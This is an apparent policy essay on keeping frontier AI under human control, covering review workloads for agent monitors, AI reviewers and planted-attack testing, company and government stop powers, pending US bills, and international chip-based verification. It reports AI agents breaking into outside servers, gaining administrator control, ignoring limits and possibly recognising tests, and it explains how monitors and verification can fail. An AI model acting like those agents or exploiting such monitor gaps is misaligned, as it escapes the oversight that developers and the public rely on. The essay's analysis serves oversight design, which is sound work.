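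Requiring two overseers helps less than it seems to. If each caught 14% of errors, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, and they made mistakes independently, together they would catch 26%. The true figure would probably be lower, because two people looking at the same misleading screen would probably miss many of the same errors.

### A million actions a day

Even excellent reviewers face a problem of volume. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, roughly the output of 3,500 agents like the one that managed the group leader's correspondence, and 100 of those actions are harmful. If an automatic monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 8% of the flags that reach people are correct.

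| | 1 million actions a day | 100 million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 9,000 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Review time at three minutes a flag | about 55 hours | about 5,450 hours |
| Reviewers needed, at eight hours each | 7 | about 680 |
| Harmful actions that pass unflagged | 10 | 1,000 |

Seven reviewers are affordable. But the table's figures hold only if they judge every flag correctly, and because 92% of the flags are false, they will come to expect that nothing is wrong. If they approved 24.2% of the harmful actions they reviewed, as Hossain and colleagues' best-informed group did, another 22 would go ahead, for a total of 32. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 88 of the 100 harmful actions would go ahead despite the monitor and the 55 hours of review.

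At a hundred times the volume, the company could hire 680 reviewers, but it presumably bought the agents to save labour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the cost of oversight can undermine the reason for using agents. If the company kept its seven reviewers, they would have 1.8 seconds for each flag. They could not keep up even if the monitor never raised a false alarm, because the 9,000 correct flags alone would take 450 hours a day.

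The monitor in the example is also rather good. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how an early version of the company's AI reviewer performed on real actions. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of those that overstepped what the user had asked for, though the second figure comes from only 52 cases. At these rates, people would get about 4,080 flags a day, of which 2% would be real, and would need 204 hours to review them.

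Making a monitor more cautious quickly increases the number of false alarms. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer, used alone, missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions but wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. In the example, it would catch about ten more harmful actions a day but raise 81,000 more false alarms.

### AI that reviews AI

The usual remedy is to let AI do most of the reviewing. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the coding agent normally receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person has to step in only if the agent asks for permission or if the software judges that it is making no progress, which happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People no longer decide about most flags, so their workload stays small. But this approach relies on the agent to look for a safer method rather than a way around the block, and the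 agents in the OpenAI incident did not respect limits that reliably.

There is decent evidence that AI reviewers prevent harm. Hossain and colleagues used an automatic monitor to block actions that conflicted with the user's instructions. Across 120 runs in which someone had tried to mislead the agent, the monitor reduced the number with a harmful result from 52 to 6, and the agent still completed nearly as many legitimate tasks. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with an AI reviewer. Customers chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

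AI can also help human reviewers without replacing them, as the screen that connected the invoices to the auditor did, but the reviewers then depend on its summaries. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could create the automation bias it was meant to reduce, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice the error. Their monitor also needs complete records. When some were missing, it detected 64% of multi-step violations, down from 86%.

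Someone therefore has to check the checker's work. Using a second AI model for this helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Anthropic's agent and its reviewer are both Claude models, and a flaw in their shared training could lead both to accept the same bad action. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the reviewer to reduce the risk that they sway it toward approval.

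Spot checks by people hardly work when harm is rare. In the example with a million actions, the monitor leaves nearly 999,000 unflagged, and ten of those are harmful. An inspector who spent 50 hours examining 1,000 of the unflagged actions at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one.

Planting known dangers works much better. If the inspector slips 1,000 harmful actions into a safe copy of the system and the monitor stops 900, she knows its catch rate for actions of that kind is 90%, give or take two percentage points. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray pictures. Apollo Research did something like this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It kept some attacks secret so Anthropic could not tune its reviewer to them. Over the exercise, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

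Planted tests measure only the dangers that testers think of, and the monitor might detect that they are tests. But they give people a task they can do well, because testing a monitor occasionally is easier than judging a constant stream of actions. People are also still needed for questions that a machine cannot settle from its records. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, and the user is the best person to ask about consent.

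If the monitor's catch rate dropped from 90% to 60%, someone would have to take the agents offline until engineers had repaired the monitor, but the inspector who ran the test may not have the authority to order that.

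## Who inside a country can stop a dangerous system?

If the UN adopted human control as a goal, companies and national authorities would have to carry it out. A developer can usually stop its own model, but a government may be unable to if it doesn't meet all four conditions that Rosenbacke and colleagues set for institutional control: information, authority, independence and time.

### How each condition can be missing

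Information can get stuck inside a company, as the early warnings at OpenAI did in May 2026, and governments know even less. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of American advocacy groups that included ARI said that neither lawmakers nor the public have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. The coalition also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents where they lost control of such models.

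A regulator with the legal power to act may still not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and expressed concern about it for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. An AI regulator that had never halted a model might hesitate in the same way, especially if the halt would cost a company billions.

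Evaluators usually lose their independence because of money. Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and approved them until both firms collapsed. NASA requires a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check any software that could endanger astronauts. By that standard, even an honest evaluator is not independent if the developer can cancel her contract.

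The people responsible for a system can't stop it in time if it acts faster than they can decide what to do. Stock exchanges handle this by setting in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so nobody has to decide in a panic. A developer could similarly decide in advance to stop any agent found outside its permitted network immediately and discuss the incident afterwards.

The conditions can also conflict. An outsider who is independent of the company usually knows less about its models than the staff do, and consulting her takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a supervisor will always depend on the laboratory for access and partly for expertise, but their rules would limit this dependence and make it visible.

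### Three questions and three measures

Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is answerable for saying yes?
- Which outsiders check the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens once AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

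A company could easily answer all three with reassuring phrases, so an acceptable answer must name the person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement takes effect, and include a number that somebody else can measure. The company must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has done either. A laboratory might, for example, make three claims that a reporter could check: since 1 March its head of research, Maria Lind, has decided whether training runs continue; colleagues challenged 40 of her decisions and she changed six; and outside observers watched her team halt a run in May.

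Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures. One is to name a person responsible for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. The public would see a summary, but the objectors' names would stay with the supervisor so that junior staff could object safely. If something went wrong, reviewers would judge how the person made the decision rather than its outcome. Judging outcomes might lead decision-makers to avoid hard decisions, like surgeons who refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates low.

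The record would also cover AI agents, which can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. They call the figure rough because a company that sells control tools paid for the survey.

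Another measure is a supervisor with the power to halt certain work at frontier laboratories. An independent team would work inside each laboratory, paid from a pool that all the laboratories fund. The team would take a concern to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If none of them resolved it, the supervisor could halt three actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, so the company could not dismiss her.

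The last measure is to publish, for each new model, how long the developer took to build it and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had set in advance. Suppose a developer builds a model every 120 days and one team needs 150 days to review each one. When the team finishes reviewing the fifth model, the developer has already built the seventh. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". Each laboratory would publish what it must finish checking before it takes the next step, and a pause would follow if those checks were unfinished. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that checking must always be quicker than building, or that a fast review is necessarily a poor one.

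### Is publication a useful first step?

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories only to publish their arrangements. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop a system would come later, followed by a law. They argue that a laboratory loses little by going first, because it can publish its arrangements without slowing down or revealing what its models can do.

Publishing the answers would probably help even if nobody outside the company read them. A company that tries to write down who can halt its agents at three in the morning may find that nobody can, and it is better to learn this while writing than during an incident. Published answers would also let customers, insurers and investors compare companies, though Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this creates pressure only if buyers ask for the answers and act on them.

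The paper's evidence that small starts grow is weaker. It lists fifty older mechanisms, from quarantine to the football referee, and finds that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But the list includes only mechanisms that survived, not rules that one party adopted and later dropped, so it cannot show how often a small start grows. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

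California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic still had their incidents. The incidents don't count heavily against publication, because a framework describes policies and doesn't have to name the person who can stop a run. They do suggest that documents alone are not enough and that the details of enforcement will matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will have consequences well beyond the state.

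Publication is worth having, mainly because it improves information. It gives nobody new authority, and Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves expect markets to take a round of published answers as a sign that someone has dealt with the problem. Governments would make that mistake more likely if they waited to see how publication went.

### What governments can order now

The European Union has the clearest written powers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw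 or recall it.

Article 93 of the Act uses the word "request" for that last power, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €50 billion, the fine could reach €1.5 billion. The power is strongest over access to the European market, and a developer could leave that market and keep running the same model in Texas.

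The United States has no comparable statute, but its government has forced a company to withdraw frontier models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

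The June order shows that a government can have frontier models withdrawn without an AI law if it has power over the company. But the order is a poor template for oversight. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so they provide no standard for deciding whether a model is safe. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Companies therefore cannot know what would trigger the next order, and the public cannot tell whether officials are responding to a real danger or punishing a company they resent.

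The White House has since moved towards outside checks. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

China controls the release of models to the public. Under its Interim Measures of 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can order a company to suspend its service. These rules were written largely to regulate content, and they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. Chinese officials surely have informal ways to make a company stop an internal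 project, but outsiders can seldom see them used.

All three systems work best on models that companies offer to customers. The power to block a release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents involved were research models.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

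| | Who evaluates models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

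The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since it was introduced. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The July version would have replaced some state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, called it "a visibility bill at heart", built on transparency, audits and incident reports and backed by an emergency power. The July version would have required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents. Developers that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI over three years would have needed an annual independent audit as well.

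Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and the first to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give Hugging Face a clear claim if the same thing happened again.

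*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months after it did. Developers released several generations of models in the 18 months before December 2026.

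An older proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, connects legal authority with technical control more directly than the three bills do. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would also require the largest developers to be able to comply. No law now guarantees this, according to a statement of support published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, one of the sponsors.

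California legislators introduced two more bills in early December. The ASSURE Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that the biggest developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, welcome it in *Analyzing SB 27* because it could slow AI development. The bill's limits would start on 1 April 2027, well before most of the SAFE AI Act's limits could.

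None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two main federal bills have none. Democrats take over Congress in January, which probably improves the bills' chances, but President Trump could veto any of them.

### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This could give evaluators much more information. An evaluator who reads internal messages and talks with staff over lunch may hear about a strange log file, whereas one who receives a finished model for a week of tests would not.

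Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that it lacks what makes bank supervision work. A bank must pay its supervisor, and it knows from the start that the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. The supervisor can also freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk, a pass and the right to publish has none of these powers.

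In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would stop a company from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Paying evaluators from a common fund, and having someone other than the company assign them, would remove most of the temptation to do so.

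Government evaluators, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on the company they evaluate for their pay, and their department could act on what they found. But they would answer to politicians, and an administration that wanted to help a favoured company or punish one it disliked might pressure them. Fixed terms and a duty to publish reasons for each decision would reduce this risk, as would keeping some independent evaluators alongside the official ones.

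*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for a regulator that must declare a model safe. It matters less to an evaluator who only has to notice AI agents operating where they shouldn't be, which is a good reason to place evaluators inside companies before the science of testing is ready.

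### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei proposed a fuller set of rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

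The wait is the most interesting part because it addresses time, the condition that most other proposals neglect. In the earlier example, a developer built a model every 120 days and reviewers needed 150. If a 60-day wait stopped all work on the next model, each cycle would last 180 days and the reviewers would keep up. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because staff could keep working on the next model with older tools. A fixed wait would also become too short if reviews took longer as models became more capable.

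David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator serves the companies it is supposed to regulate, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that rules written by today's leading AI companies would burden their rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that audits and safety teams have fixed costs, which the biggest companies can bear most easily, and conclude that the laboratories must not write the rules.

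Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met that test, since the agents took only a limited amount of data. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

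The charge fits the November plan less well. A government power to block training would apply to Anthropic's own next model, and a company trying to avoid strict rules would be unlikely to propose it. A law can also exempt small rivals, as in the July FRONTIER Act, whose audit requirement started at $1 billion in spending. Groups outside the leading companies want regulation too. In ARI's letter, signatories such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies".

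Rejecting the plan would not end regulatory capture either. American officials now decide about models case by case, without published criteria, which rewards companies with good connections in Washington. Amodei may well want rules that suit Anthropic, but some of those rules could still be good. Lawmakers can guard against capture by setting the thresholds and choosing the evaluators without the companies.

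### An imagined case

Suppose a Californian company that also sells models in Europe is testing 500 unreleased agents meant to improve its own software. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor reports that several agents have used a stored password to enter a cloud supplier's servers in Dublin without permission. Nobody is hurt, and the supplier hasn't noticed.

At this point only the company knows. If the engineer on duty has a system like OpenAI's and permission to use it, she can stop the agents within a minute. No regulator could act sooner, so whether she has permission matters more than anything that follows.

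The EU's AI Act may not apply to a model the company hasn't released, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But most large American developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which covers risks throughout a model's life, including development. They agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model to the AI Office within five days. The office could then ask for documents, evaluate the model and request measures, which would probably take weeks. Withdrawing the model from the market would have little effect, since no customer has it.

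The supplier in Dublin might have to act sooner. EU cybersecurity law gives cloud companies 24 hours after discovering a significant incident to send the national authorities an early warning. But the outside organisations in Anthropic's cases had mostly noticed nothing, so the shortest legal deadline in this case depends on whether the AI company tells the supplier about the incident.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This break-in might not qualify, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the agents had just used a password they found, the company could reasonably decide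 that it had nothing to report.

California could fine the company for hiding a reportable incident, but SB 53 does not empower the state to halt the test. The federal Commerce Department might try export controls again, but these govern who may receive a technology, so they are better suited to taking a model away from customers than to ending a test on the developer's own computers. Federal officials would also have to learn of the incident first, and the framework that gives them early access to models is voluntary.

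Once the SAFE AI Act was fully in force, government evaluators would be working in the building. They would have tested the agents before the company used them internally, and with proper access they could learn of the alert the same morning. They could call the Commerce Department, and the Secretary could order a halt that day if the danger seemed serious and immediate. A break-in without injuries might not meet that standard, but an evaluator could at least explain that the agents had the skills to do much more harm.

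| | Who outside the company learns of it | Deadline for the company | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | The AI Office, if the company reports | Five days, under the voluntary code | The Commission can request measures, backed by fines, if the Act applies |
| US practice | California's emergency office, if the incident qualifies | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | The Commerce Department, perhaps, through export controls |
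| SAFE AI Act in full force | Government evaluators on site | They may know the same day without a report | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

The bill would do much less during its first 18 months. The Secretary could already issue emergency orders, but most of the measures that would help her decide when to issue one, including on-site evaluators, would not have started. Congress could fix this by sending evaluators in when it grants the emergency power, even if the detailed safety standards came later.

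Even then, the evaluators would be in California. If the company were running the 500 agents in a data centre in the Gulf, the Secretary could order the company to stop them, but she would need someone other than the evaluators to confirm that it had.

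## How could an international body verify human control?

An international body would face the Commerce Secretary's problem with the data centre in the Gulf in every country, and it could enter a building only if the government there let it in. A more basic difficulty is that control is a capacity, which nobody can observe directly. A visitor to a fire station can't see whether the crew could put out a fire, but she can count the engines, look up how long the crew took to reach the last ten fires, and set off the alarm to see how they respond. Inspectors of AI developers would have to rely on similar indirect evidence.

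### What inspectors would measure

The Call for Control gives a new institution three functions: setting standards, enabling verification and convening states at capability thresholds. Each function needs a different kind of measurement.

Following the lesson from the weapons talks, standards should be worded specifically enough for two inspectors to agree on whether a developer complies. An example is "a developer shall stop every copy of a model on its own computers within 60 seconds of an order, and demonstrate this to an outside witness twice a year".

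Verification means checking what a developer or government has declared against what others can find out, such as how many chips are in a building or which model answered the test questions.

A meeting of states needs a trigger that is hard to dispute and comes early enough for the meeting to matter. If the trigger were a test of a finished model, ministers might not meet until the developer's staff had been using the model for weeks.

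| Stand-in | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Roughly how capable a model may be, but nothing about oversight, authority or technical control | Better methods get the same ability from less computing |
| Test results | What overseers know about a model's abilities and behaviour | The model may recognise the test, or the testers may overlook a danger |
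| Incident reports | How quickly oversight noticed a failure and technical control ended it | Good monitoring produces more reports than bad monitoring |
| Safety cases | Why a developer believes its oversight and technical control are adequate | The developer writes the argument and may leave something out |
| Tested shutdowns | Technical control over the computers in the test | Staff may have prepared for the test, and copies elsewhere keep running |
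| Records of decisions | Who had authority, and whether they ever used it to say no | Staff can write a tidy record afterwards |

An international body would learn more about human control from shutdown tests and decision records than from computing power, though it would be tempted to rely on computing power because that is the easiest of these to count. Neither the tests nor the records require new technology. An inspector could arrive unannounced, choose a running job and ask the engineer on duty to end it. If the engineer first needed approval from three managers, the inspector would learn who has the authority to stop the job as well as whether it can be stopped.

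Test scores are a weaker basis for oversight. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and that overseers should rely on inquiry instead. Inspectors would still need scores, but they should be free to ask their own questions about strange results.

Some developers already publish numbers that relate more closely to control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. The outside evaluators that Amodei promised to let in would monitor these figures. An international body could ask every frontier developer for the same three measurements, but it would first have to define them, since two companies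 could easily count "research performed by AI" differently.

### Safety cases

A safety case is the kind of structured argument that OpenAI wants before frontier training continues. It starts with a main claim, such as "these agents cannot seriously harm anyone outside the company during training", and supports it with claims that would together make it true. These might be that the agents cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would notice within five minutes if they did, and that staff could then stop them within one minute. Each supporting claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempted break-outs, the monitor's catch rate on planted attacks, or the log of the last shutdown test.

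The inspector can then challenge whichever claim looks weakest. This approach suits an international body because companies with very different systems can support the same main claim in different ways, so the body would not have to prescribe a technology that might be obsolete in a year.

Safety cases can give false confidence when their parts are less independent than they look. Suppose each of the three protections fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. But an agent that gained administrator control of the company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did on one research cluster, might disable all three at once. The rate of joint failure could then be close to one in 100.

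The people who write a safety case may also believe its conclusion before they start. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, partly because those involved had assumed that a plane with 30 years of service must be safe. An international body would therefore need its own experts, with enough time to challenge safety cases.

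### Incident reports

The most useful incident report for governments to share would probably be a short form recording when the problem began, when someone recognised it and when someone stopped it. The gaps between these times are about the most direct measure of control available.

By this measure, OpenAI took weeks to recognise the summer escape but minutes to recognise the one in September, when OpenAI's weak point was the shutdown. A count of incidents would not have shown this change.

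Counts also depend heavily on definitions. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic found four incidents in its own records. Nobody applied the same definition to both companies, so these figures do not show that one is twenty times worse than the other. A country that reports no incidents may have excellent safeguards or no monitors.

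Sharing reports can also be dangerous, because a full account of how an agent broke into a server can help others do the same, and a government might use it against a rival. The body could send every state a short notice within a day and give the technical details only to those who need them to make repairs. It could also keep reporting separate from punishment. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot take away their licences, and an engineer at an AI company might be more open under a similar arrangement.

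### How to check what states and companies declare

Incident reports and safety cases come from the organisations under inspection, so an international body would need ways to check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the fullest survey of verification methods. It assumes that the cheater might be a government with plenty of money and skilled hackers, which would be harder to check than an ordinary company. Most of the methods it covers start from AI chips, because chips are physical objects and only a few firms can make the advanced ones.

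**Chip registries.** The manufacturer records each chip's serial number, and every later owner reports where the chip is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding identity checks on buyers, like those banks run on new customers. Registering new chips is mainly administrative work. Chips that companies bought before the registry existed are harder to register, because inspectors would have to find them through owners' declarations and site visits, and might never find smuggled ones.

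A registry would also need the United States and China as members. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Without the United States and China, a registry would miss about nine tenths of that capacity.

**Location checks.** A chip could confirm its location by answering a coded message from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and answers to several servers narrow down the area. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key, so someone who extracted the key could have a different machine answer from the declared location while the chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart thought chips probably needed better protection against tampering before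 anyone could depend on this method.

**Data-centre inspection.** Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips, compare the total with the declared number, and install cameras to check that no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart concluded that this could begin immediately. The obstacle is that governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. The chips' operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. The operator would then try to show that the unexplained computing time is too little for a forbidden training run. Rerunning jobs requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

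A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links would be fast enough to answer customers' questions but too slow to train a large model across many groups. This probably needs only small changes to existing equipment and regular visits to check that nobody has added a cable.

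**On-chip records.** A secure processor attached to each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. An inspector could compare the snapshots with the job the company declared, without seeing the company's secrets. If someone opened the casing, the device would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but most systems of this kind need longer.

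**Secret evaluation.** A country may want proof that a rival's model is safe, while the rival refuses to hand over the weights. Some chips already have a sealed area that runs only programs both sides have approved. The model's owner loads the weights there and the inspector loads the test questions, and neither can read what the other has loaded. A digital fingerprint of the weights shows whether the tested model is the one the owner actually uses. However, a determined government may be able to break into the sealed area on existing chips. The method also doesn't fix a poor test, so a model that recognises tests could still behave well in the sealed area and differently in use.

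**Whistleblowers and interviews** require no new technology and can reveal things that chips don't record. An engineer may know that her company spent a week rehearsing for a shutdown test that was supposed to be unannounced, or that it runs a second cluster under another firm's name. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to be effective for many kinds of claim. It will work less well in countries where people could be imprisoned for talking to an international inspector, so a body that relied on it heavily would learn more about open societies than closed ones.

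**National intelligence.** Governments already watch each other with satellites, intercepted messages and spies. American and Soviet arms control treaties in the 1970s relied on such monitoring, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre by its cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. A UN body would also depend on what its members chose to share. The intelligence on Iraqi weapons that the United States presented to the Security Council in 2003 turned out to be badly wrong.

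Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research. They were still fairly hopeful, because access can often replace technology. For example, a government that lets inspectors into its data centres doesn't have to wait for a tamper-proof chip. An agreement could therefore start with visits, cameras, interviews and a registry, and become less intrusive as the technology improved. This would be politically awkward, because the most intrusive methods would come first, when trust was lowest.

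### A threshold of 10^26 operations

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, but they consider the science too immature for that and use the size of a training run as a proxy. Legislators have often used the same proxy, and 10^26 operations is a common threshold.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so to finish in that time the developer needs about 32,000 chips running throughout.

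A training run of this size is difficult to hide. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1 billion. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site would need about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The manufacturer, the electricity company and the builders would all know about the site, and it would be visible in good satellite images. This early visibility is the best argument for a computing threshold, because a developer has to plan the run, and could be required to declare it, before the model exists.

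But outsiders would see the site without seeing the run itself. The largest developers have far more than 32,000 chips and use most of them for permitted work. Suppose a site has 40,000 chips. It can supply 3.6 million chip-days in 90 days, and the forbidden run would need 2.9 million. To rule out such a run in that period, the operator would have to account for only about 20% of the site's chip-days. Over a whole year, however, the site supplies 14.6 million chip-days, and the operator would have to account for about 80% of them. Inspectors who check each quarter separately could therefore miss a run spread over the year.

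A developer could also split the work between sites. Seven data centres with 5,000 chips each would be enough if they could train one model together, and methods for this are improving. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The 128-chip groups would help because a single isolated group would need about 62 years to complete the run.

The line itself becomes less useful as research makes training more efficient. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year:

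| Years after setting the line | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

Faster chips would reduce the last column further.

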